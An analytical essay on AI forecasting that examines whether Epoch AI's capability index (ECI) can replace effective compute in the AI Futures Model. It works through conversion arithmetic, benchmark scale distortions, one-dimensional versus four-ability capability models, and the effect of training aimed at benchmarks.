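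Other forecasting models also rely on effective compute. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, investment adds to a stock of effective compute, which determines how many kinds of work AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.

### The switch to ECI

One of the developers wrote in the discussion beneath the December announcement that the group would like to interpret effective compute as abstract capability "or ECI or something". The AI Futures Project gave two reasons for displaying ECI by default from August 2026: effective compute needs a capability metric anyway, and the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

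The first reason is sound, but it would justify showing any reasonable capability metric. The group asked why it should favour ECI over time horizon, but its two reasons explain only why it moved away from effective compute. Choosing ECI in particular has to be justified by other advantages, such as the range of tasks and models it covers.

The second reason is a criticism of the model's equations as well as its display, because the simulation still multiplies one figure for training compute by one figure for software. In the same update, the group gave training compute a larger role by simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly. In the new version, a better method helps only after the company has trained a model with it, so very fast acceleration is less likely than before. The change also lets the group estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute.

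### Converting effective compute into index points

The group treats ECI as an affine map of the logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = a + b × log₁₀ E

The constant b is the number of points per OOM. To find a and b, the group requires the formula to reproduce the best ECI at the time of the update, 161, and its growth rate, 15 points a year. Let E₀ be effective compute at that time and G the number of OOMs by which it was growing each year. Then

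b = 15 / G and a = 161 − b × log₁₀ E₀

and substituting these into the first equation gives

ECI = 161 + 15 × log₁₀(E / E₀) / G

The choice of reference method no longer matters if changing it would multiply E and E₀ by the same factor. The expression log₁₀(E / E₀) / G is the number of years of progress since August 2026 at the August 2026 rate, so a displayed ECI of 191 means two such years of progress. The only benchmark data the display uses are the level and growth rate in August 2026.

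To calculate b, a forecaster also needs G, which nobody knows well. The table uses an assumed growth rate for training compute of 5x a year (0.70 OOMs) and a range of rates for software progress, from 2x to 50x a year, which is Ho's 80% interval. The results are arithmetic from these growth rates, not estimates by the AI Futures Project.

| Efficiency gain (times a year) | Growth of effective compute (OOMs a year) | Points per OOM | Points a year from compute | Points a year from software |
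|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 2.40 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 10.6 |

Faster software progress means fewer points per OOM, because the same 15 points a year are spread over more growth in effective compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, which would give 15 points per OOM. The growth rate of the index matters less. Using Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year instead of 15 lowers the 12.8 in the table to 11.9 and the 8.8 to 8.2.

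On the ECI scale, the average slope that Ho and colleagues found for the three Llama families is about 9.2 points per OOM. This estimate of b needs no assumption about software progress, but the slopes for individual families range from 6.6 to 11, so it doesn't constrain b much.

The value of b doesn't affect the forecast as long as compute and software both keep growing at their present rates, because every row of the table adds up to 15 points a year. It matters if one of those rates changes. For example, if training compute stopped growing and software somehow kept its pace, a further 30 points would take 4.9 years if efficiency tripled each year and 3.4 years if it rose tenfold each year.

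The forecaster must also measure G and the growth of the index under the same conditions. Until August, the group assumed in its code that effective compute was growing as fast as it would have with human researchers alone, which became less accurate as AI began to help. Suppose that effective compute would grow by 1.5 OOMs a year with human researchers alone but actually grows by 1.7. Dividing the observed 15 points by 1.5 gives 10 points per OOM instead of 8.8. Multiplying that by the actual 1.7 OOMs then gives a forecast of 17 points a year, so the model reaches every milestone too early. The group described this error in terms of measures such as time horizon and corrected it in the same update.

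### Three uses of the index

The August change only relabelled an axis of a simulation that still runs on effective compute. The S-shaped curve for automated coding has the same shape on either scale, and no forecast date changes. The new label lets readers compare the model's path with the scores that Epoch AI publishes. If growth stays at 15 points a year, the best score should be about 176 in August 2027. If it turns out to be 170, AI may have progressed more slowly than the model predicted, or the conversion may have been wrong. Readers may also mistake the graph for a forecast based on a long record of benchmark results.

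A forecaster can also use index data to calibrate the model, by estimating some of its relationships from the scores of real AI systems. The AI Futures Project does this with revenue, finding that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. In terms of effective compute, revenue is then proportional to E^(b/15). With b at 8.8 points per OOM, a tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies revenue by 3.9, and with b at 12.8 it multiplies revenue by 7.1. The group notes that revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

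The group's estimate of how fast coding uplift is growing also relies on an index. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift was 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began to use internally several months later. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of ECI, so the group replaced the model's actual date with the later date when the trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The adjustment makes sense if an unusually large jump in capability caused the jump in uplift, but it doesn't correct for other weaknesses in the comparison, such as the use of a median for one model and a geometric mean for the other.

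Calibrating the model with an index has a large practical advantage, because developers of closed models publish benchmark scores much more often than compute figures. But errors in the index then affect the forecast. If Epoch AI revises its scores, or developers tune their models to the benchmarks, the estimated relationships change even though the AI systems haven't.

The index can also replace the entire input model. The forecaster draws a line through past scores and extends it to the score at which she expects the milestone. She doesn't need to know g, C or b, and anyone can check the line against new scores. The AI Futures Project's November forecast moved toward this approach when it extrapolated the speed-up of research per ECI point.

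In the discussion of the December model, one critic argued that until shortly before full coding automation, a straight line through time would predict better than a model of inputs. The critic's example was computer chips, whose progress up to 2010 followed calendar time slightly more closely than cumulative investment. A reply cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, who compared forecasts that assume costs fall steadily over time with forecasts that assume costs fall as cumulative production grows. The production-based forecasts did slightly better, but the results were close because production had usually grown exponentially. When inputs grow steadily, the two kinds of forecast are almost the same, so the straight line's past accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will predict once inputs stop growing steadily.

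A forecast without inputs can't represent a shortage of chips or a company that hands its research to AI. It can also depend heavily on a few recent scores. After METR's report on Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines, the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked whether they were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph" (the AECI is Anthropic's version of the index).

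A forecaster can keep some of the input model without measuring effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats time horizon as an unspecified function of effective compute and assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. It can then relate the growth of time horizon to the growth of compute. A forecaster could try the same approach with ECI. However, the assumption about labour rules out AI researchers accelerating software progress without more chips, so the method wouldn't suit a forecast in which that matters.

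ECI can't take over every role of effective compute in the AI Futures Model. Since E = g × C, the conversion can also be written as

ECI = a + b × log₁₀ g + b × log₁₀ C

A score gives the sum of the terms on the right but doesn't separate g from C. The research equation requires a separate value for g, because ideas get harder to find as software improves, not as companies buy more chips. A score also doesn't show how many copies of an AI a company can run. Two companies with equally capable models could have very different amounts of automated labour, which matters in both *GATE* and the AI Futures Model.

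### What the substitution assumes

People who follow AI closely often use the two quantities interchangeably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for example, describes the pace of progress "as measured in effective compute or something like ECI". In casual use this does little harm. The full argument for replacing effective compute with ECI in a forecast has five premises:

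1. One number captures the capability that matters for the forecast.
2. Equal steps on the index are equal multiples of effective compute. Raising a model from 140 to 150 takes the same multiple as raising it from 150 to 160.
3. The conversion between the two stays fixed over time and is the same for every laboratory.
4. The index tracks the forecast's target, such as the ability to replace a company's software engineers.
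5. The causes of growth keep their proportions, so that training compute, software and anything else that raises scores contribute about the same shares as before.

Not every use of the index needs all five premises. If they are all false, relabelling an axis still can't change the forecast date, but the displayed scores won't match the ones Epoch AI publishes. A forecaster who extrapolates the index over time never converts it into effective compute, so the conversion doesn't have to be linear or fixed. Her forecast still depends on the index measuring the right thing and on the causes of its growth continuing much as before.

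If a forecaster combines a relationship estimated in index points with a simulation that runs on effective compute, calibration depends on the conversion between them. Suppose a tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points at first but only 5 once the index passes 170. Going from 170 to a milestone at 190 would then take four orders of magnitude, but the original conversion would predict two. A similar error can arise between companies. If one laboratory tunes its models to the benchmarks more than another does, its models will have a higher ECI at the same effective compute, as measured by practical work.

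An index could satisfy the premises about conversion and still predict the target poorly. A reader of the December post made a similar argument about time horizon. Time horizon and the speed-up of AI research both depend on effective compute, so evidence that time horizon rises faster with effective compute than expected doesn't by itself mean that an automated coder needs less effective compute. Likewise, if a forecaster learns that ECI gains 12 points per OOM instead of 9, she may need to raise the score she requires for the automated coder instead of bringing the date forward.

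While compute and software grow in stable proportion, mistakes about what causes the growth in scores don't show up in forecasts. A forecaster who credits compute with 8.9 of the 15 points a year will predict the same scores as one who credits it with 6.2. Their forecasts will diverge once that proportion changes, and both will also go wrong if a new cause becomes important. For example, if scores rise because models reason for longer at run time, a forecaster using a fixed conversion will count the gain as software progress.

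## Whether index points correspond to fixed multiples of effective compute

The conversion ECI = a + b × log₁₀ E makes every index point correspond to the same multiple of effective compute. At 8.8 points per order of magnitude, one point means about 30% more effective compute, whether a model scores 110 or 160.

If ECI is the measure of capability in the definition r(E) = t(C), every model's ECI score equals r(E), the score that the reference method would reach with that model's effective compute. An ECI point therefore corresponds to a fixed multiple of effective compute only if the reference method gains the same number of points from each tenfold rise in compute.

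In practice, a forecaster also has to assume that better methods shift the line relating index scores to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. Nobody scales up abandoned methods, so evidence about the slope has to come from newer ones, and it applies to the reference method used to define effective compute only if the slopes are equal.

### Scores and compute within a family of models

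The most direct test is to measure the slope within a family of models trained by the same recipe. In the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, the slope averaged about 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Including distilled models let them add Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose slope converts to 8.2 points. A line fitted to all their models, whatever the recipe, gives 12.1 points (95% interval 10.4 to 13.2), but some of that increase is probably due to better software rather than more compute.

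These results make a slope of around nine plausible, but they don't show that the slope is constant. Fitting a slope assumes a straight line, and four models per family are too few to reveal much of a curve. Ho and colleagues warn that the true relationship may not be linear and that better methods may change the slope, but they didn't have enough data to check either possibility in detail.

The table uses Epoch AI's later scores to compare neighbouring model sizes within Llama 3.1 and within Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models. Each developer trained every size in its family on roughly the same amount of text, so training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The last two columns are calculated from the scores and model sizes, and are not Epoch AI's estimates.

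| Step (billions of parameters) | Rise in ECI | Rise in compute (OOMs) | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 to 1.5 | 15.1 | 0.48 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 to 3 | 4.9 | 0.30 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 7 | 5.5 | 0.37 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 to 14 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 to 32 | 3.1 | 0.36 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 | 10.1 | 0.94 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 | 3.5 | 0.76 | 5 |

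In both families, each further tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points as the models grow. If the reference method behaved the same way, a point near the top of its range would correspond to a much larger multiple of compute than a point near the bottom.

The table supports only tentative conclusions, for two reasons. First, the scores are imprecise, especially for small models. The 90% interval for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder runs from 63 to 99, and the Llama 2 scores show no clear pattern, since the 34-billion-parameter model scores a point lower than the 13-billion one. Second, the flattening may come from holding the training text fixed, since returns diminish faster when only parameters increase than when data increases too. The slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated have the same weakness, because the models within each of their families were also trained on similar amounts of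 text.

The table's highest score is 129, and neither family in it includes a reasoning model. The AI Futures Project applies its conversion to scores of 161 and above. Even if the Llama scores fell on a perfectly straight line, we could not tell from them how many points correspond to an OOM in that range.

### Why equal intervals are a modelling choice

The number of index points per multiple of effective compute might also vary because of how the index converts benchmark scores into distances. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on the same test. The two gaps are equal in percentage points, but on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, the capability gap between 70% and 90% is 1.6 times the gap between 50% and 70%. Both scales put the models in the same order, but steady progress in percentage points here looks like acceleration on the capability scale.

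To check whether the data favoured their S-shaped curve, Ho and colleagues refitted the index with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. With this line, equal gains in percentage points count as equal gains in capability until a test is too easy or too hard. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores left out of it, the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%. Benchmark results therefore give almost no reason to prefer the distances between index scores under one fit to those under the other.

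This choice probably matters little for the broad trend, because the two curves differ mainly near the lowest and highest scores, and most models score in the middle on at least a few benchmarks. A more important assumption is Epoch AI's use of the same curve shape for every benchmark, apart from difficulty and steepness. If scores on harder tests rose with capability along a different kind of curve, the index could stretch or shrink at the top while still fitting the results well.

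*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal steps on a capability index are equal amounts of capability only under the assumptions of the statistical model behind it. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better AI model, but the steps must be equal to say how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the results would determine little more than the order of the AI models. He compares the index to IQ, where nobody can say whether going from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 130 to 145.

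One of Lewis's examples comes from Ho and colleagues. On their scale, with older data included, GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 units above GPT-4, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the units don't measure impressiveness.

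Lewis's critics mostly defended the usefulness of such scales instead of claiming that their intervals are real. A reader on LessWrong, where Lewis also posted the essay, pointed out that very different tests rank models similarly and that the index also tracks METR's time horizon. Lewis agreed that this was partial validation but said it mainly supports the index's ordering of models. Another reader noted that temperature scales also rest on conventions, and that engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they need. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis.

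The agreement between capability scores and time horizon deserves more weight than Lewis gives it. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from their scores to the logarithm of time horizon explained 85% of the variation. A straight line would fit poorly if one scale were badly distorted relative to the other. But the two measures could share a distortion, since METR also estimates its horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to successes and failures.

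The objection is less damaging to forecasters than it may seem, because converting index points to effective compute doesn't require a natural unit of capability. Lewis notes that effective compute doesn't supply one either, since a model with ten times the effective compute of another needn't be ten times as capable. The conversion requires only that ECI rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which researchers could check against training runs of known size. Lewis's argument does mean that forecasters can't presume this linear relationship and need such evidence to support it.

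### Testing the conversion on past growth

If an index point always represents the same multiple of effective compute, the conversion that fits present progress should also give sensible results for earlier progress.

Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year is the growth rate of the best scores since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its estimate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning is based on successive record-holders from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, fitted a single trend with one bend, rising about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

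Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with rates before and after it that convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. Their method is a weak test on its own, because it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The break comes five months before the first reasoning models, but a fitted break can easily be wrong by a few months, so those models could still be the cause.

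The following calculation combines published growth rates and isn't a result from Epoch AI or the AI Futures Project. The figure of 8.8 points per OOM assumes that the index now rises 15 points a year while training compute grows fivefold and efficiency tenfold. At that rate of exchange, 6 points a year correspond to

6 / 8.8 = 0.68 OOMs of effective compute a year

Fivefold growth in training compute alone contributes 0.70 OOMs. The implied contribution from software is therefore slightly negative, although every published estimate finds substantial software progress over the same period. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about present software progress, keeping compute growth at fivefold. An efficiency gain below 1 would mean that software got worse.

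| Assumed present efficiency gain (times a year) | Points per OOM | Implied earlier gain if ECI rose 6 points a year | Implied earlier gain if ECI rose 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The standard estimate for the earlier period is a threefold gain. To match it, efficiency would now have to be rising about 170-fold a year using the 6-point rate, or 32-fold using the 8-point rate. The upper end of Ho's 80% interval for the present gain is 50-fold, which is below the first figure but above the second.

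Using Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the index's present growth rate, instead of 15, makes little difference. The conversion falls to 8.2 points per OOM, and the implied earlier efficiency gain rises from 0.96 to 1.07. The assumed tenfold gain in efficiency isn't the source of the problem either, since the average slope of the Llama families, which requires no assumption about software progress, gives 0.9.

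The 6-point rate is much less certain. It is measured from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 126.2, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The June 2023 version scores 121.9. If the March version's true score were also 121.9, growth up to GPT-4.5 would have been about 8 points a year.

A straight line also fits the series poorly. The highest score among models without reasoning rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months. Unless GPT-4's score is too high, progress sped up even among models without reasoning.

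The figure for compute may be wrong as well. Fivefold growth is a general trend, and record-setting models may not have followed it, since a developer can set a record with a smaller, better-trained model. If those models' compute grew threefold a year and the index rose 8 points a year, a conversion of 8.8 points per tenfold increase in effective compute implies that efficiency grew 2.7 times a year, close to the standard estimate. Two moderate corrections are enough to make a fixed conversion fit that estimate, but they also imply that software progress has since sped up from 2.7 to 10 times a year.

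### What could have changed in 2024

The conversion can stay as it is if software progress really did speed up that much. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the cause, and early ones brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. At 8.8 points per OOM, a single gain of that size would explain growth of 14 points a year instead of 6 for only about 13 months, yet the faster growth continued for much longer. Epoch AI found that the best description of the data included both a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep from then on. For the conversion to hold, software would have had to keep improving at a faster rate after the initial jump.

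Some of this apparent software progress may come from increases in reinforcement learning compute that barely change total training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. While that fraction is small, a developer can multiply the compute it spends on reinforcement learning without increasing the total much. If an operation in reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores more than one in pre-training, the index can rise quickly while training compute grows at its usual pace. The index should then rise more slowly once the developer can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than the rest of its training compute.

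A steeper relationship between effective compute and index points would explain the figures without any acceleration in inputs. If training compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold throughout, each OOM of effective compute corresponded to 5.1 points before reasoning models and 11.9 points after them. The last step in the Llama 3.1 family, at about 5 points per OOM, fits the earlier figure, but most of the other measured slopes are well above it. Reasoning could have made the relationship steeper if reinforcement learning works better at larger scales, as Forethought thinks likely.

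Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, on which such models do especially well. He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Steeper slopes don't by themselves inflate the index, because the statistical model estimates and corrects for them. Lewis acknowledges that his evidence would look the same if this correction had worked properly.

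The acceleration in time horizon seems to contradict this explanation, but Lewis argues that METR's test suite also joins two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single steps in software work and its longer ones require many steps in a row, so a small improvement in reliability may raise scores more on the longer tasks. A steady improvement would then look like an acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

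Ho and colleagues provide some evidence against a large effect of this kind. They refitted their index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and the best models' rate of improvement stayed between about 10 and 15 ECI points a year in 95% of the fits, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. The refitting is a weaker check on Lewis's suggestion, because randomly omitting benchmarks leaves the newer ones just as tilted towards reasoning. A better check would score all the models using only benchmarks from before 2024, but the best models have saturated many of those. Lewis expects that the acceleration would survive a change of curve and shrink only mildly if researchers used older tests.

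A real acceleration combined with some distortion therefore seems more likely than an artefact alone. If software progress sped up, the forecaster can keep the old number of points per OOM and raise her estimate of its rate. If each OOM now yields more points, any relationship she estimated from models before September 2024 needs a new conversion. She can't distinguish these cases from index scores alone. She would also need to know how much compute went into recent models, which developers of closed models have mostly stopped disclosing.

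### How revised tests stretch a scale

METR's revision of its time-horizon suite, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, shows how much a change of test can alter a growth rate. Costa compared the results of seven AI systems on the old and new versions, using a logarithmic scale on which each unit is a doubling. If the revision had only multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope of the line linking the two versions would be 1. He estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

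A slope of 1.206 means that one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If one model's horizon was eight times as long as another's on the old suite, it would be about 12 times as long on the new one. A doubling time of seven months would become 5.8 months without any change in the AI systems.

A uniform stretch does little harm if researchers rescore every model on the new version. If they instead join old scores for early models to new scores for later ones, a steady trend would appear to speed up by about 21% at the join, and a forecaster who applied a fixed conversion would mistake this for faster growth in effective compute.

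The size of the stretch is uncertain because the sample has only seven systems. Leaving out any one of them gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on a single system. But Costa calculates that a sample like this would detect a stretch of the size he found only 63% of the time.

He also compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options and more questions that require reasoning. The result depended on how he expressed the scores. In percentage points, the slope was 1.31, which suggests that the new test spreads the models further apart. With the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, the slope was 0.98, which suggests almost no stretch, though the 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.16 allows a moderate stretch in either direction. The choice of curve therefore affects both the distances within one test and whether a new test appears to continue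 the old scale.

ECI has a separate slope for each benchmark, so it can correct for a uniform stretch if enough models have taken both old and new tests. This gives it more protection than a simple chain of old and new scores, but the correction has to be repeated as the tests change. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven of the 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI added to its collection around the start of July feed into the index.

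The newest benchmarks matter most at the top of the scale, where the best models have few useful older results to connect them to the rest of the scale. If these benchmarks stretched the scale by a fifth and the fit did not correct for it, 8.8 points per OOM would become about 10.6. A forecaster who kept the old figure would read a 15-point rise as 1.7 OOMs of effective compute when the true growth was 1.4. Costa estimates that detecting even a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, if their scores were as noisy and widely spread as those in his samples.

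## Whether one number can stand for capability

Even if every index point corresponded to the same multiple of effective compute, a forecast could still be wrong because the index reduces capability to one number. Suppose an automated coder needs both programming skill and good judgement about what to build, but only programming skill is improving quickly. A score that combines the two will keep rising, and a forecaster who extrapolates from it will expect the automated coder too early. She can rely on one number only if the abilities her milestone requires have risen together and are likely to keep doing so.

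### Why one score predicts so much

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Subject matter made little difference, with a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

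Ho and colleagues tested the one-dimensional equation behind ECI more strictly by using it to predict each model's score on each benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average, and for those with more than 40 they explained 81%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, these figures imply typical errors of about 11 and 9 points. Predictions that accurate can easily separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but they can't reliably rank this year's leading models on a particular test.

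Comparing models from different years also makes the correlations look stronger. Suppose two tests measure unrelated skills and developers work on both every year. Newer models will then beat older ones on both tests, so the scores will be highly correlated even though neither skill helps with the other. Epoch AI says this partly explains why METR's time horizon and FrontierMath correlate so well with other benchmarks, although current models do differ on them.

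The idea that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark results is older than ECI. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to about 100 public language models, calling their approach observational scaling laws. They summarised each model's scores as a small number of capabilities and proposed that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. That proposal is close to the reasoning behind effective compute. A year later, Ho and colleagues simplified the approach by using one capability instead of several and leaving compute out of the calculation.

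### Specialisation and "Claudiness"

A one-dimensional model's errors are informative if they follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers considered this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

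Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns across the whole index using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in each missing score with an estimate based on the five most similar models.

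The first component accounted for about half the variation, whereas with 20 unrelated benchmarks and many models each component would account for only about 5%. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. This component therefore looks like general capability. The second was much smaller, and only just larger than Epoch AI would have expected from a table of random numbers. The remaining components were indistinguishable from noise. However, filling gaps with the scores of similar models probably makes the table look more regular than it would with the real results.

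The second component gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark results look almost the same in both worlds. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's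 work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

An index is a safer guide for forecasters if scores in different areas move together because the underlying abilities are closely linked than if they have done so because developers chose to spend money on everything at once. In the second case, if a company put most of its effort into automating its own research, its models could reach that milestone sooner than their overall scores suggested, and their scores in other areas might stall.

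Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for, though outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training. A video game comes fairly close. Epoch AI had models play the deck-building strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Their training data might have included a decade of advice about the game, so researchers also tested them on its sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top human players. This suggests that some ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but skills that developers trained for other reasons, such as using a computer, could also have helped.

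Models specialise enough that the leader can depend on which benchmarks are used. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra also set a record of 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The software engineering score matters more for forecasting the automated coder, and Fable 5.1's three-point lead on it amounts to two or three months of progress at recent rates.

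### A model with four abilities

A one-dimensional scale describes people even less well than it describes AI models. Most people get nearly full marks on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ranking can't place people both above and below these models, which is a problem for forecasting when AI will match human workers.

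In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an extension of ECI that gives every test-taker four abilities. It included nine groups of people as test-takers, ranging from average humans to committees of experts. The expected score of test-taker m on benchmark b is

f_b + (1 − f_b) × σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in ECI. The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and each a is a positive weight that determines how much an ability counts on that benchmark. The difficulty is d_b, and f_b is the score that guessing would earn.

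The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each one.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract puzzles) | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and WMDP's chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group |
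| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval and the Remote Labor Index (long tasks) | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the leading models |

A test's name can suggest more than the test measures. On WMDP's chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But those questions reward broad recall, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can do chemistry research.

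Getting these axes required strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so few data, many arrangements of abilities and weights fit about equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The runs still produced different axes after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. They produced the same axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, would probably improve on the one before, by more if more time had passed. With three axes instead of four, the results differed between runs even under both assumptions.

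The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-dimensional version did. It scored about 1,000 higher on the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy, with a margin of error of 33. Adding the two assumptions to the four-axis model had raised its score by only 107. This is good evidence against placing people and AI models on one scale, but weaker evidence that AI models alone need four dimensions, because the one-dimensional version also had to fit the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy. Epoch AI, which analysed only AI models, found one clear dimension and a doubtful second.

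Even with the axes settled, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. On average, those runs put people 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. They also moved 18 older or smaller AI models on the agentic axis, but hardly changed the positions of the leading ones. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the existing data which is right. In the other six runs, the best models have only just caught up with skilled generalists at long tasks. In these four, they are about to overtake every human group at long tasks but still solve abstract puzzles less well than the average person.

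More benchmark results would help most where the missing ones follow a pattern. The legacy axis may partly reflect when researchers ran the tests, since the eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024. The assumption about model families also makes trends along the axes less informative. Unlike ECI, the four-axis model uses release dates, so a recent release with few scores may rank above its predecessor partly because the researchers assumed it would.

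The equation is also limited because it lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. On a task that needs two abilities equally, it gives a model with abilities of 2 and 0 the same score as one with 1 and 1, because it adds the abilities. If the task instead requires success on both abilities separately, and we multiply two S-shaped curves, the uneven model scores 44% and the balanced one 53%. The researchers tried an equation of this second kind but couldn't get the calculation to settle on an answer. An intermediate version settled only under heavy constraints and predicted less well. These results may reflect the sparse data more than the tasks, since much professional work does seem to need several abilities at once.

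### Training for the tests

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare training aimed at benchmarks to teaching pupils to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. If the training carries over only partly to other work, the benchmark score rises more than the model's usefulness does.

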